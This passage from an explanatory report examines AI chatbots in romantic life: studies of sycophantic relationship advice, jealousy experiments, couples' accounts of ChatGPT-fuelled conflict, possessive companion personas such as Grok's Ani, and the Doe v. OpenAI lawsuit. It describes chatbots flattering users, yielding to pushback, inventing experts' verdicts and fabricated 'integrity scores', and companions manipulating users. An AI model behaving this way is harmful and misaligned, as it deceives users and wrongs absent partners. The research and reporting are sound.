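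These models are now old. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, tested four newer ones on posts from the same forum. They scored whether a response validated the poster, softened its criticism, or accepted the poster's description of events. They also took 1,000 conflicts in which the forum had cleared the poster, asked the model for a verdict from each side in turn, and counted how often it cleared both. The table gives the share of flattering results across all four measures, in the public app and in the programming interface that developers and most researchers use.

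| Model | Public app | Programming interface |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 81.6% | 63.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.8% | 45.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 60.5% | 68.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 57.4% | 47.1% |

Three of the four chatbots were more flattering in the app than through the programming interface, so studies that use the interface may underestimate how much flattery ordinary users get. Softened criticism can simply be tact, however, so clearing both people of blame is a better measure of flattery. DeepSeek cleared both people in 43% of conflicts in its app and 82% through the programming interface.

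Figures from real conversations are lower. Anthropic sampled a million Claude conversations from March and April 2026 and used an automatic classifier to find those seeking personal guidance. According to results quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2026), 9% of guidance conversations included sycophantic behaviour, but 25% of those about relationships did. Anthropic was evaluating its own product, but its figure should be lower anyway because most people who ask for advice are less clearly in the wrong than the Reddit posters. The company then trained Claude Opus 4.7 on new examples of relationship guidance and found that its sycophancy rate was half that of Opus 4.6.

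### How a one-sided account becomes a verdict

Suppose a man tells a chatbot that his girlfriend humiliated him by flirting with a colleague at a party, so he drove home without her. "Humiliated" and "flirting" are his interpretations. He doesn't mention that she had introduced him to the colleague or that she had no other way home, and the chatbot can't ask her for her account.

If the chatbot replies that it must have hurt to watch her flirt, it treats his interpretation as fact. Klem and Peters give a similar example from the posts in which the forum had blamed the poster. The poster was uneasy about a wife's closeness to a male coworker, and DeepSeek replied that it was natural to feel "a bit jealous or threatened". The reply may be true and kind, but it doesn't question whether there was any threat.

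The chatbot may move from his feelings to his conduct and tell him that leaving was understandable, which implies that she gave him a reason to leave. If she had written to it first, it might have told her that she was not at fault. In one of Klem and Peters' examples, a 15-year-old was angry that their mother had gone out for drinks without making dinner, and the model's answer was that the teenager was not in the wrong. When the researchers rewrote the story from the mother's side, its answer was that she was not in the wrong either.

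In *Sweet Talkers*, Choi, Hao and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash whether they were sure after the models answered each of 2,400 requests for romantic advice. In their second responses, both models accepted the user's premises more often and challenged the user's conduct less, although Gemini's conduct score changed much less than GPT-5 Mini's. The automatic scores for accepting premises often disagreed with human ones, so the direction of that result is more reliable than its size. Anthropic, quoted in Quantum Zeitgeist's *Claude Cuts Sycophancy 50% in New Relationship Guidance Models*, says that pushback from users, combined with hearing only one side, makes it harder for its model Claude to stay neutral.

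By now the man may believe he has an outside opinion. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments often called the flattering AI "objective" or "fair", and flattery had a stronger effect on those who saw their adviser as more objective. He can then ask the chatbot to write to his girlfriend. She receives a calm, fluent message about her behaviour, and the detection experiments suggest that she won't suspect an AI wrote it.

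Liesel Sharabi, who directs a laboratory on relationships and technology at Arizona State University, said it would help if the man also told the chatbot his partner's side. But she told ABC News that this wouldn't stop the flattery, and he would still be the one describing his partner's side.

### What flattering advice does to the user

Cheng and colleagues tested the effect on users in three experiments, two of which appeared in the 2025 version. In the first two, participants imagined being someone whom the Reddit forum had blamed, and read an AI response that either approved of that person's actions or agreed with the forum. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict from their own past in eight rounds of live chat with a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat their actions either as reasonable and justified or as unreasonable and unjustified.

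Afterwards, they rated how right they had been and how willing they were to repair things, for example by apologising or changing their behaviour. The table shows the differences between the flattered and criticised groups on these seven-point scales.

| Experiment | Participants | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, with a warm or machine-like tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
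| Imagined conflict, with advice credited to a human or an AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Own past conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Neither the tone nor the supposed source made a significant difference to these results. The effects were smaller when the conflict was real, perhaps because people already had settled views about it. In the live chat, flattery made people about 25% more convinced that they were right and 10% less willing to repair the relationship.

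Participants also wrote letters to the other person in the conflict. Half of the flattered group apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the criticised group. The flattering responses were less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view, which may help explain the gap. This is the closest the experiments came to measuring an effect on the other person, but nobody received the letters.

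Users rated the flattering responses 9% to 15% higher in quality, and in the live chat they trusted the model more and were 13% more inclined to use it again. A company that trains its models on user ratings would therefore tend to make them more flattering, harming people who can't rate the conversation.

### Evidence that AI advice does no harm, or helps

These experiments compared a chatbot that approved of users with one that condemned them. They included no neutral chatbot and no group without advice, so the difference in results could be due to approval making people stubborn or condemnation making them more willing to apologise.

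*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) compared a flattering chatbot with a neutral one in an additional study of 1,099 people. Those who had discussed a conflict with the flattering chatbot blamed the other person no more than those who had used the neutral one, and were no worse at taking the other person's perspective. This is the strongest evidence against the idea that flattery turns users against their partners.

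The two studies could be reconciled if most of the effect Cheng and colleagues found came from the criticism, or if neutral responses are also slightly flattering. Cheng and colleagues report that people often took neutral responses as approval, which would make a neutral chatbot a poor baseline. The studies also measured different things, and a man can understand his girlfriend's point of view but still refuse to apologise.

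If criticism caused most of the effect, AI advice can help people in conflict by making them more willing to repair things. But the critical chatbot was instructed to find fault with whatever the user had done. That may help someone who left a girlfriend stranded at a party, but the same chatbot would also blame a woman for hiding money from a controlling husband. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026), which proposes a training method meant to reduce flattery, therefore also reports how often its models become too critical.

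Most of these effects come from a single conversation. Ibrahim and colleagues also ran a three-week study with 1,364 Americans, in which those with a chatbot discussed personal problems with it 12 times. Users of the flattering chatbot ended up slightly less satisfied with their real-world social interactions than users of the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7), but they spent no less time with other people. A flattering chatbot could affect even a partner the user never mentions, because it makes being understood seem so easy. In a shorter experiment, people who had just talked to one expected that making someone close to them understand would take more effort, though this effect was weaker for romantic partners than for friends and family.

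*Tailored to you* (2026) cites a study by Luettgau and colleagues in which people had 20-minute conversations with an AI and then reported following its advice on matters such as relationships. But both Cheng and colleagues and Ibrahim and colleagues questioned only the users. To measure the effect on users' partners, researchers could recruit couples, randomly give one partner a flattering or a neutral chatbot for a few months, and ask the other partner how their arguments ended and whether the apologies seemed sincere.

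## Experiments on jealousy of chatbots and robots

A chatbot or robot can make a partner jealous only if the partner sees it as a rival. Researchers have mostly tested this by asking people to imagine a partner using such a machine. Participants generally expected to mind, though usually less than they would mind a human rival.

### Early studies of imagined robots

In an online study published in 2018, 848 heterosexual women from Germany imagined their partner having sex with another woman, a human-like female robot or a machine-like one. The sex itself made the women more uncomfortable when the rival was human. But the robots caused at least as much discomfort as a woman did about feeling inadequate and about the partner sharing his time and emotions. This fits Ellis and Weinstein's view that jealous people fear losing what a relationship gives them, since an evening a man spends with a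 robot is also time away from his partner.

Women's attitudes to robots, their tendency to see machines as human-like and their views on sexual exclusivity explained why some minded a partner having sex with a robot more than others did. Self-esteem and self-rated attractiveness did not, so an insecure partner is not necessarily easier to provoke with a machine.

*Friends, Lovers or Nothing* (Nordmo, Næss and colleagues, 2020) included men and compared two kinds of robot. In the study, 163 women and 114 men read a text in Norwegian about a robot in 2035. Some read about a sex robot that looks and feels human but cannot form a relationship. Others read about a "platonic love robot", which exists only in a small microphone and speaker, gets to know its owner and cannot have sex.

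Participants then imagined a partner using the robot and imagined using it themselves. Each measure combined answers to three questions into a score from 3 to 21. The table shows how much higher scores were for the sex robot than for the love robot, calculated from the paper's regressions.

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Jealousy if a partner had the robot | +1.7 | −0.3 |
| Dislike of a partner having it | +1.5 | −0.5 |
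| Expected dislike from a partner if they had it themselves | +2.3 | −0.1 |

All three differences were statistically significant only for women. Evolutionary psychologists generally find that women are more jealous of emotional infidelity and men of sexual infidelity, so Nordmo and colleagues had predicted that women would be more jealous of the love robot. They found the opposite. They count the result for dislike as confirming their hypothesis, even though that hypothesis was that women would object more to the love robot.

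The sex robot had a body and the love robot did not, so the women may have been reacting to the body rather than the sex. Participants' sex, age and belief in the technology, together with the type of robot, explained only about 3% of the variation in jealousy. Most participants were students, and the researchers recruited mainly through social media. Mads Arnestad, one of the researchers, acknowledged in PsyPost's *Men incorrectly believe their female partners would be okay with them having a futuristic sex robot* (2020) that people find it hard to predict their feelings about something so hypothetical.

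Participants scored an average of 17.6 for dislike and 14.8 for jealousy. People can want a robot out of the house without being jealous of it, so a man who buys one to make his girlfriend jealous may disgust her without making her jealous.

### Chatbots compared with devices and people

Prochazka and Brooks (2024), in *Digital Lovers and Jealousy*, did more to separate emotional features from physical ones. One experiment varied how well a "virtual friend" chatbot could engage its user socially and emotionally. The other compared physical technologies, including sex toys, virtual reality and sex robots. People expected to feel more jealousy and anger when the chatbot was more emotionally capable or the device more physically sophisticated. They expected stronger reactions to sex robots than to toys or virtual reality, but expected jealousy and anger were low overall.

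So a rival can provoke jealousy without having a body. The experiments are less informative about whether a very good chatbot would provoke more jealousy than a sex robot, because they varied the two features separately. Chatbots have also become much better at emotional conversation since these studies, and if Prochazka and Brooks are right, people should now find them more threatening.

A master's thesis from Florida Atlantic University, *Examining Relationship Jealousy Towards Artificial Intelligence Using the Response Escalation Paradigm* (2024), compared AI and human rivals more directly. Participants did a task designed by Huelsnitz et al., rating their jealousy over five stages as a partner got involved with either a human or an AI in virtual reality. At the first stage, they were more jealous of the human. Jealousy rose over the stages in every condition, including with the AI, so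 someone who isn't bothered by a partner's first few chats with an AI may still become jealous later.

People with no stake in the relationship also judge sex with a machine less harshly than sex with a human. In 2020, Kunnari, Repo and colleagues ran two experiments, with 172 and 260 participants, that used stories about a brothel customer to measure disapproval rather than jealousy. Participants condemned paying for a sex robot less than paying for a human sex worker, especially if the customer was married. They were unsure whether using a sex robot while in a monogamous relationship counts as infidelity.

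News Arena's *Does flirting with an AI companion count as cheating?* (2026) describes a more recent, unpublished survey of 1,815 Canadian adults. About three-quarters said they would react negatively to a partner's use of a romantic AI companion. Their reactions were about as negative as those to dating apps and webcamming, which involve another human, and more negative than those to AI pornography or sex toys.

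Sexual content alone can't explain why a companion can seem worse than pornography, because pornography has plenty of it. People may object most to a combination of sex and affection, which many companions offer. Nordmo and colleagues deliberately separated the two in their robots, so their finding that Norwegian women minded the sex robot more than the love robot doesn't contradict this explanation.

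The survey did not show that people consider a chatbot as bad as a human affair, since using a dating app is not yet an affair. Vice's *People Are Cheating on Their Partners With AI* reports that nearly a third of singles call sexting with an AI infidelity, while 72% call sexting with another human a dealbreaker. It concludes that bots are "just a step behind" people, but the second figure is more than twice the first, and calling something a dealbreaker is not the same as calling it infidelity.

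These studies do not show how much secrecy, a voice or a memory of past conversations matters. The love robot in the Norwegian study could talk and got to know its owner, but the study did not compare it with a version that lacked speech or memory. Secrecy may matter a lot, and nearly two-thirds of the companion users in the Canadian survey had kept their use from their partner. To test its effect, an experimenter could describe the same flirtatious chats to all participants, but tell half that their partner had mentioned the chatbot over dinner and the other half that they had found the chats by accident.

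### Differences between men and women

In the Norwegian study, women expected to be more jealous than men, by about 1.6 points out of a possible 18, whichever robot they read about. In the Canadian survey, women were about twice as likely as men to say that using a romantic companion is cheating. Prochazka and Brooks also found sex differences, but the Florida thesis found no significant ones.

Women therefore probably object somewhat more on average, though calling something cheating is not a measure of jealousy. The evidence that the sexes are jealous of different kinds of machine is much weaker. In the Norwegian study, the type of robot had a significant effect on women's jealousy and not on men's, but the difference between those two effects was not itself significant. The German study included only women, so it can't be used to compare the sexes.

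If women do object more, Nordmo and colleagues suggest, it may be because men see sex with a robot as masturbation while women see it as cheating. They also point out that manufacturers have mainly marketed sex dolls and robots to men. Neither explanation would fit a chatbot boyfriend as well.

### Would provoking a partner with an AI work?

Participants in these experiments imagined a partner who used an AI for its own sake, so none of the experiments tested using one to make a partner jealous. The results suggest that many people would be upset to find a companion app on a partner's phone, but someone trying to provoke jealousy wants the app to be found, and the partner may realize this. If a man reads a chatbot's compliments aloud at breakfast, his girlfriend has evidence mainly that he wants a reaction, whereas months of hidden messages would be evidence that he is attached to the chatbot.

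People who try to provoke a partner may also misjudge the reaction. Participants in the Norwegian study seemed to expect a partner to feel as they did. Women expected men to object more to a sex robot than to a love robot, but men who imagined a partner owning one objected about equally to both. Nordmo and colleagues did not question couples, so some of these women may have been right about their own partners.

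Even real jealousy may not produce the result the provoker wants. In *An Experimental Test of Jealousy's Evolved Function*, Arnocky, Kubinec and colleagues (2024) asked 222 people in committed relationships to imagine either a partner's infidelity or a neutral scenario. Those who imagined infidelity became more jealous, and the more jealous people were, the more they intended to do to keep their partner. This seems to favour provocation, but the researchers did not assign jealousy separately from the scenario, so people who were already more committed may have both felt more jealous and intended to do more. Some ways of keeping a partner are also harmful, as Buss's list of tactics shows.

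By contrast, people in the experiments that ScienceBlog reported pulled back from their partner. The results may differ because these people faced an outsider's interest in their partner rather than their partner's infidelity. A partner's use of a companion app is closer to imagined infidelity, because the partner is the one paying attention to someone else. The results of Arnocky and colleagues are therefore the better guide, but they concern a human rival and cover only what people intend to do.

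### Companions that act jealous themselves

Some companies sell AI companions that act jealous of the people in a user's life. The best-documented example is Grok's anime character Ani, which Elon Musk's xAI launched in July 2025. Euronews (2025) reported that xAI was hiring an engineer to work on "waifus", a Japanese term for fictional characters who become romantic partners.

According to Know Your Meme's *Grok Ani AI Companion*, on 14 July, the day Musk announced the feature, an X user posted what they claimed were Ani's instructions. A copy published as *xAI Ani System Prompt* describes Ani as the user's "CRAZY IN LOVE girlfriend", who is in a codependent relationship with the user and expects "UNDIVIDED ADORATION". It also describes the character as "EXTREMELY JEALOUS" and possessive, and instructs the model to shout expletives when jealous.

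xAI has not confirmed this text. A month later, though, 404 Media's *Grok Exposes Underlying Prompts for Its AI Personas* reported that Grok's own website was exposing the instructions for several characters, including Ani. That makes the copy more credible, but it may not be exact.

The leaked text never mentions a human partner or specifies what should make Ani jealous, so the model has to infer the triggers from the conversation. A user who says he is signing off because his wife is home gives it an obvious cue.

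xAI may have softened the character since then. A profile on a fan site, Tech Dev Notes' *Ani*, calls it "Subtly Overly Possessive" and mentions expletives only as a response to rudeness. But the same page also describes Ani as "extremely jealous and possessive", and xAI does not appear to have announced a change. The milder wording could simply be the site's own.

Later tests suggest that any change did not remove the behaviour from all of Grok's companions. For Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026), testers used Grok between November 2025 and January 2026 with accounts representing 13- to 17-year-olds. The companions were possessive, compared themselves with users' real friends, and presented themselves as more understanding and trustworthy than the people in users' lives. Users could raise their "relationship level" by spending more time talking to a companion. The testers did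 not measure effects on real teenagers or on anyone's romantic partner.

Like Ani, Replika has expressed jealousy. A researcher who spent four weeks in a simulated romance with it also recorded expressions of anger and fear, along with happier emotions.

It is unclear whether a companion scripted to act jealous turns users against their human partners. The closest experimental evidence concerns how companions respond when users try to leave a conversation. In one experiment in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), participants chatted with a companion for 15 minutes, sent a farewell and received a reply before they could end the conversation. Manipulative replies increased engagement after the farewell by up to 14 times, but needy or coercive wording caused the strongest backlash. A jealous outburst could therefore drive users away from the companion instead of from their partner.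 Even if users never think worse of their partner, manipulative replies may still reduce the time they spend together.

Some users think they owe an AI partner fidelity. In interviews for *The AI Amplifier Effect* (2026), one participant said that being involved with both an AI and a human would be disrespectful to the AI, but planned to end the AI relationship on meeting someone in real life. Another had both kinds of partner, and said the human offered more companionship while the AI provided "a sense of love". A third liked not having to worry about upsetting an AI partner, an advantage that a companion like Ani would remove.

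## Accounts from couples in conflict

A chatbot can come between partners even if neither is attached to it, when one of them asks it who is right and brings the answer back to the argument. The fullest account is Harrison Dupré's *ChatGPT Is Blowing Up Marriages as Spouses Use AI*, a September 2025 investigation for the news site Futurism. Harrison Dupré interviewed more than a dozen people who say that a chatbot played a key role in the end of a marriage or long relationship, and reviewed chat logs, messages between spouses and court records. The interviewees are anonymous, and nearly all were in the middle of a divorce, often with a custody battle. Police had arrested one of the spouses for domestic violence, but most of the complaints are about things said or written.

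### A recording from a family car

In one recording that Harrison Dupré obtained, a married couple, both women, are in a moving car with their two young children in the back seat. The woman in the passenger seat recently asked for a separation and has been asking her spouse not to fight in front of the children. The driver takes out a phone and starts ChatGPT's Voice Mode to talk to the model aloud. She describes her complaints in leading terms and asks for an analysis as if "a million therapists" were going to "read and weigh in".

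ChatGPT replies loudly that most marriage therapists would probably consider the passenger's behaviour "unfair and emotionally harmful". It repeats the driver's wording and doesn't question her version. It also describes the request not to fight in front of the children as "avoidance through boundaries". The driver murmurs "that's right" and "see?", while the passenger tries to interrupt and at one point begs her to watch the road.

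The driver asked ChatGPT what a million therapists would think, and it made up an answer from the driver's account alone. The passenger therefore heard one person's complaint as if most therapists agreed with it. A more honest answer would have been that ChatGPT couldn't know what they would think, and that a good therapist would want to hear from the other spouse.

It is less clear how much information the model had about who was listening. It criticised the request about the children, so one of the two women must have mentioned that request, which might have suggested that the children were nearby. The passenger's interruptions were another clue, if the phone picked them up and the model could tell the voices apart. It could at least have asked whether anyone else was there. The driver knew who was listening. According to the passenger, her spouse regularly put ChatGPT on speakerphone and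 complained to it within her earshot when she wanted to go to bed or stop arguing.

### Diagnoses and verdicts

One man told Harrison Dupré that after a disagreement his spouse would consult ChatGPT and tell him that, according to the chatbot, he was not a supportive partner. Good's *Girlfriend uses ChatGPT to form ‘well-constructed’ arguments during couple’s fights* describes a Reddit post in which a 25-year-old said that their girlfriend of eight months left arguments to consult ChatGPT and came back with a point-by-point case. When the poster objected, she replied that, according to ChatGPT, they were "insecure" or lacked the "emotional bandwidth" to understand her. The poster mainly complained that she wrote the prompts, so the chatbot would agree with her before anyone else had explained anything.

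A diagnosis like this is hard to dispute, because an insecure person would also object to being called insecure. A partner can also use it to counter a professional's opinion. One woman said her husband quoted ChatGPT in couples counselling when the counsellor challenged him, and then refused to go back.

Several of Harrison Dupré's interviewees said that their spouses had suddenly accused them of abuse after long conversations with ChatGPT. The interviewees deny the abuse. The Irish magazine Image describes a woman who photographed the grounds from her and her husband's coffee and asked ChatGPT to read them. ChatGPT replied that he was fantasising about a woman whose name began with E, and that this woman was trying to destroy the family. Within days the wife had told him to leave and started legal proceedings. Her husband said she had always had a weakness for trendy beliefs, so a human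 fortune-teller might have had the same effect.

### Old disputes and machine-written messages

One husband in the Futurism investigation had been with his wife for almost 15 years. They nearly separated in 2023 but reconciled, and he thought the next two years were very good. Then, in summer 2025, arguments they had settled years earlier came back. He eventually realised that his wife had been going over them in long conversations with ChatGPT. Within about four weeks the marriage collapsed. A chatbot might revive a quarrel like this without being especially biased, because it hasn't been told that the couple resolved it and responds to an old grievance as if it were new.

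Later, after the couple had agreed to divorce, his wife broke an agreement to avoid large purchases. He was furious and spent the evening messaging ChatGPT himself. It called her behaviour manipulative and calculating, said she had crossed a major line, and suggested what his lawyer should file. The next day his lawyer told him it was fine. This is one of the most informative accounts in the investigation because the user tells it himself and his lawyer checked ChatGPT's judgement. American family lawyers have complained of similar cases. *AI används för att ge råd i skilsmässor* (Stenlund, 2026) cites their warnings that AI-generated filings and mistaken legal arguments create extra work and raise clients' costs.

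Several spouses also received AI-written messages as the relationship ended. One man said his wife now wrote to him about everything from court matters to childcare almost entirely in ChatGPT's words, and that he felt "treated like an employee". A woman received "pages and pages" defending her husband's point of view. She finally told him to stop sending them, but offered to discuss what he had learned from ChatGPT if he put it in his own words. She said he could produce 30 pages almost instantly, which made it impossible to communicate. This problem would be worse in a custody dispute, where a parent can't safely ignore a long message because it might contain something about the children.

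Children can receive AI-written messages too. When the couple who had reconciled in 2023 were fighting again, their 10-year-old son overheard and texted them, "please don't get a divorce". His mother had ChatGPT write the reply.

These recipients recognised the AI, unlike most participants in the experiments on ghostwritten messages. In one of Bustle's accounts, a 21-year-old called Claire turned to her boyfriend for comfort after nearly having an accident in a blizzard. He texted back that his "system" was telling him there was "too much input", and her younger sister asked why he sounded like a chatbot. People who don't notice the AI can't complain about it, so such stories don't show that partners usually notice.

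### What therapists call triangulation

Therapists use the word *triangulation* for bringing in an outsider, such as a friend, a parent or now a chatbot, to ease tension between two people. Faith Drew, a family therapist in Arizona, says in Michigan Public's *He said, she said, it said* (2025) that this can be useful, but that it goes wrong when someone takes a problem to the outsider and never returns to work it out with their partner. In The Irish Times' *It’s like my husband has got himself an AI therapist* (2026), a wife says she feels "very judged by AI", while her husband says he now feels "fully heard".

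The Michigan Public report, by the NPR journalist Emma Bowman, is mainly about her attempt to use ChatGPT as a couples' counsellor. David, her boyfriend of less than six months, agreed to take part. She recorded a conversation in which he talked about his anxiety and she accused him of spiralling and monologuing, then uploaded the transcript to ChatGPT and asked about it. Its answer suggested that she was carrying a burnout level of emotional labour. When she pushed for a more objective answer, it still gave her the credit, and David asked why she was the one who got "clear communication".

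ChatGPT had both sides of that conversation, so it can't have favoured her only because it heard one side. It may have flattered whoever was asking. Myra Cheng, who led the main study of flattering advice, gave Bowman another possible explanation, that models absorb stereotypes from their training data, including that women do most of the emotional work in relationships. If David had uploaded the same transcript from his own account, the answer might have helped distinguish these explanations.

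Bowman got a better result by asking about herself. Drew had recommended the question "What is my role in the conflict?" Bowman told ChatGPT not to cast blame, gave it a text in which David said she accused him of not listening, and asked what was missing on her end. After much flattery, it gave an answer she found accurate, and she acknowledged that David had been doing a lot for her lately. She concluded that the chatbot had defused some disagreements but was too quick to take sides and to call something a pattern.

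In *ChatGPT, help me draft a breakup text*, Wang and Luppi (2026) use the term "covert triad" for a relationship in which one partner uses an AI, without the other knowing, to help interpret the other and decide what to say. The term doesn't cover using AI just to correct spelling. They analysed 131 public posts, videos and articles from 2023 to 2026, and found that partners who learned of the AI reacted badly far more often than well. One wife discovered that her husband had used ChatGPT for every card he had given her and for several months of apologies. Another woman was annoyed that her husband had needed help to write to her, but decided it showed that he cared.

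Some people discover that their partner has been discussing them with a chatbot by reading the chats, as Haupt (2026) reports in *The New Relationship Minefield*. Lindsey Hall came across her boyfriend's conversation on his computer while he was asleep. She told Bustle that it had lasted nearly two months and covered her appearance and her past. As she remembers it, ChatGPT told him he should consider ending the relationship. Claire found her boyfriend's chats by logging into his account with a password he had shared for something else. His latest question was "How do I explain the breakup?" He said she had violated his privacy, with some justification, although he had been giving the chatbot screenshots of her messages.

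Couples who use a chatbot together give more positive accounts. One woman in Wang and Luppi's collection said that she and her boyfriend turned on Voice Mode during a recurring argument about chores and asked it to "translate" each side to the other. She found it "weirdly helpful" because neither of them had to be the bad guy. The driver in the Futurism recording also used Voice Mode, but she alone decided what to ask. Couples who shared a chatbot in *Scaffolded Vulnerability* (2026) described it as impartial and a possible "sanity check" in disputes, but they were study participants who were not divorcing.

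Users say private use can also calm conflict. In interviews for *From Content to Strategy* (2026), one user said AI had made her less harsh, and several said it had helped them see a parent's or partner's point of view. The Week's *How AI chatbots are ending marriages* describes the journalist Jessie Hewitson, who had ChatGPT soften messages she would otherwise have sent her husband in a fury. She said one of ChatGPT's notes "melted" him and he sent a lovely reply.

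### When a chatbot helps someone recognise abuse

Some people credit a chatbot with helping them leave an abusive partner. In *How ChatGPT Helped Me Realize I was in Another Abusive Relationship*, the podcaster Ash (2025) says ChatGPT helped her recognise the abuse and find the strength to leave. *The Intersection of ChatGPT and Reddit* (Ahuja, DeSena and Spiegel, 2024) describes a post from a forum for survivors of "narcissistic abuse". The poster had given ChatGPT messages from an ex and asked it to check them for emotionally abusive tactics and write a reply to "my narcissistic ex". The poster found the answers enormously validating, and many others wrote that they kept similar chats for reassurance. Ahuja and colleagues suggest that counsellors might recommend ChatGPT for short-term support, but that people in acute distress should preferably call a crisis hotline.

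This is close to what the divorcing spouses complained about. A user shares a partner's words, includes the diagnosis in the prompt, and the model confirms it. This may help a frightened person stop blaming themselves if the partner really is abusive, but otherwise it wrongs someone who has no chance to reply. The model could receive identical conversations in both cases. The accused spouse's denial doesn't settle the matter either, since abusive people also deny abuse. Harrison Dupré acknowledges that some of the marriages may have been bad, in which case advice to leave may have been sound.

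A model that sympathised more with absent partners could fail people who have been abused. In June 2026, a Mumsnet user called Asq complained that ChatGPT kept siding with a man who had caused her "a lot of issues", in a thread titled *Has anyone found ChatGPT too sympathetic towards an ex?* She suspected it did this because she had once told it she liked hearing him described kindly. If so, ChatGPT was still tailoring its answers to her, but to a preference she no longer had. Another user advised her to tell it that she was the victim, and she replied that this didn't work.

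A chatbot can also comfort someone without judging the absent partner. In *A chatbot saved my life*, published in Maclean's, a man asks ChatGPT why his wife left him. It answers, "We can never know what she might have been thinking", offers a few possible reasons, and asks him to describe what happened. According to *Gender Disparities in LLM-Based Intimate Partner Violence Detection* (2026), the US National Domestic Violence Hotline recommends Ruth, one of the specialised chatbots for people who have been abused.

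### How far to trust these accounts

Harrison Dupré's interviewees already blamed a chatbot for their breakup, so their stories can't show how often this happens. Most were telling one side of a divorce, and a parent fighting for custody has a reason to portray the other parent as irrational. Wang and Luppi drew on 62 accounts from users but only 26 from people whose partners used AI. They found some of these accounts with searches such as "boyfriend using AI to text me", which they acknowledge probably over-represents hidden and contested use.

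The same story can appear in more than one source. Wang and Luppi quote a Vice article about a man who felt "ambushed" by a robot's opinions when he argued with his girlfriend. The wording is so close to that of the Reddit post Good described that both are almost certainly about the same couple.

It is even harder to tell whether the chatbot caused the breakups. People in unhappy relationships are more likely to ask for advice about them, and Harrison Dupré's interviewees acknowledged earlier problems, including money, substance abuse and clashes over raising children. The car recording is stronger evidence because it doesn't depend on anyone's memory, but that marriage had been in trouble for months. Without ChatGPT, the driver might have phoned a sympathetic friend, although a friend who heard children in the background might have told her to stop.

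Most of these accounts concern chatbots from 2024 and 2025. Newer models still flattered users in Klem and Peters' tests, and similar complaints have continued. In *A párkapcsolatokban és a magyar pszichológiai rendelőkben is komoly kríziseket okozhat*, Szabó (2026) reports that Hungarian couples therapists see conflicts over clients using ChatGPT to write their breakup messages or asking it to back them up in disputes. Such reports can't show whether the problem has become more or less common.

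When Harrison Dupré asked OpenAI for comment, a spokesperson said the company was working with experts to make ChatGPT respond with care in "sensitive moments", and that its default model had become more helpful and reliable in them. OpenAI also promised more help for people in crisis and stronger protections for teenagers. It didn't mention the spouses who have to listen to ChatGPT's judgments or read its messages. In August 2025, OpenAI had written that ChatGPT should help users think through a possible breakup without giving them an answer, but if Hall remembers correctly, ChatGPT was still giving her boyfriend an answer that autumn.

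## Harassment reports and court records

Five American court cases concern conduct worse than what most of the divorcing spouses described, including stalking, death threats and an alleged attempted murder. The defendant pleaded guilty in three of them. The other two are lawsuits against OpenAI, which rest on allegations.

Defendants who pleaded guilty in these cases admitted mainly to stalking and threats, so their pleas don't establish that a chatbot encouraged anyone. In the complaint that begins a lawsuit, the plaintiff's lawyers set out what they hope to prove. They may quote real emails and still be wrong about what caused the events.

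### An ex-girlfriend with a score of 26%

The most detailed case is *Doe v. OpenAI*, which a San Francisco woman filed in April 2026 under the name Jane Doe. Her lawyers, Edelson PC, set out her allegations in the *Complaint* (2026). Her ex-boyfriend, a 53-year-old entrepreneur, had spent months talking to GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model that OpenAI has since retired. He came to believe that he had found a cure for sleep apnea and that powerful people were watching him. He also asked ChatGPT to analyse their breakup and say who was to blame.

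ChatGPT allegedly produced dozens of reports on Doe styled as psychological assessments. One gave him a "Final Integrity Score" of 96% and her 26%. Another, the "Strict Mode Edition", rated her on 12 dimensions, including truthfulness, and also gave her 26%, which it equated to a D-minus. The reports accused her of "gaslighting", "covert psychological abuse" and "triangulation", and described her attempts to get him help as "weaponized concern". Some used a nonexistent clinical citation style.

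He sent these reports to Doe's family, friends, colleagues and clients. The driver in the Futurism recording used ChatGPT's supposed authority on one passenger, but a written report can be sent to anyone the person knows. The percentages in the reports had no real basis because ChatGPT had never heard from Doe, but a client who received one might not have realised that.

Doe has copies of the reports, so there is little doubt that they exist, but it is less certain what he typed to get them. Her lawyers acknowledge in a footnote that she had no direct access to his chats with ChatGPT, and that they relied on what he sent her, how he described his conversations, and how he behaved. They allege that ChatGPT took his side from the start, but he could have asked for the scores or even dictated them.

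In a July 2025 email, he told Doe that ChatGPT used to dispute his claims about his health but now rated him "a level 10 in sanity". He credited the change to "thousands of hours of consistent, reproducible input". If that is accurate, his persistence gradually led ChatGPT to agree with him, which would be a more extreme version of what Choi and colleagues found.

Edelson PC blames the model's design. According to the complaint, OpenAI's 2022 guidelines required its models to reject false premises, and later versions required them to stay in the conversation. Doe wants the court to stop ChatGPT from producing clinical-style analyses of identifiable people. Such a ban would have prevented the reports on her, but it could also stop ChatGPT from helping someone who pastes in an ex's messages and asks whether they are abusive. A narrower rule could allow ChatGPT to help a user understand someone's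 behaviour but prohibit it from writing a judgement of that person for the user to circulate.

### What OpenAI knew about Doe's ex-boyfriend

Around 28 August 2025, OpenAI deactivated the man's account for activity related to "Mass Casualty Weapons". He appealed, and the company upheld its decision the same day. The next day it wrote that the deactivation had been a mistake, apologised and restored his access. Doe learned of this because he was blind-copying her on his emails to OpenAI. Her lawyers describe this copying as forced contact.

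The flag concerned weapons, not Doe, and it could have been a false alarm. The emails don't show which chats triggered it. Doe's lawyers point to a chat titled "Fetal suffocation calculation". In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Orders OpenAI to Cut off (for 3 Weeks) ChatGPT Access* (2026), the law professor Eugene Volokh guesses that this title referred to the man's theory that sleep apnea in pregnant women deprives the fetus of oxygen. The complaint supports that guess, since it lists a file of his on "Fetal Asphyxiation from Maternal Sleep Apnea". If the same theory triggered the flag, restoring the account may have been a reasonable correction.

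In his next emails to OpenAI, he complained that he still didn't have his paid subscription back and included a link to one of the reports, which had Doe's name in its title. OpenAI's staff told him to check that he was logged in to the right account. He answered that this was "a matter of life or death" and that he was writing 215 scientific papers, too fast to read them. OpenAI later restored the subscription.

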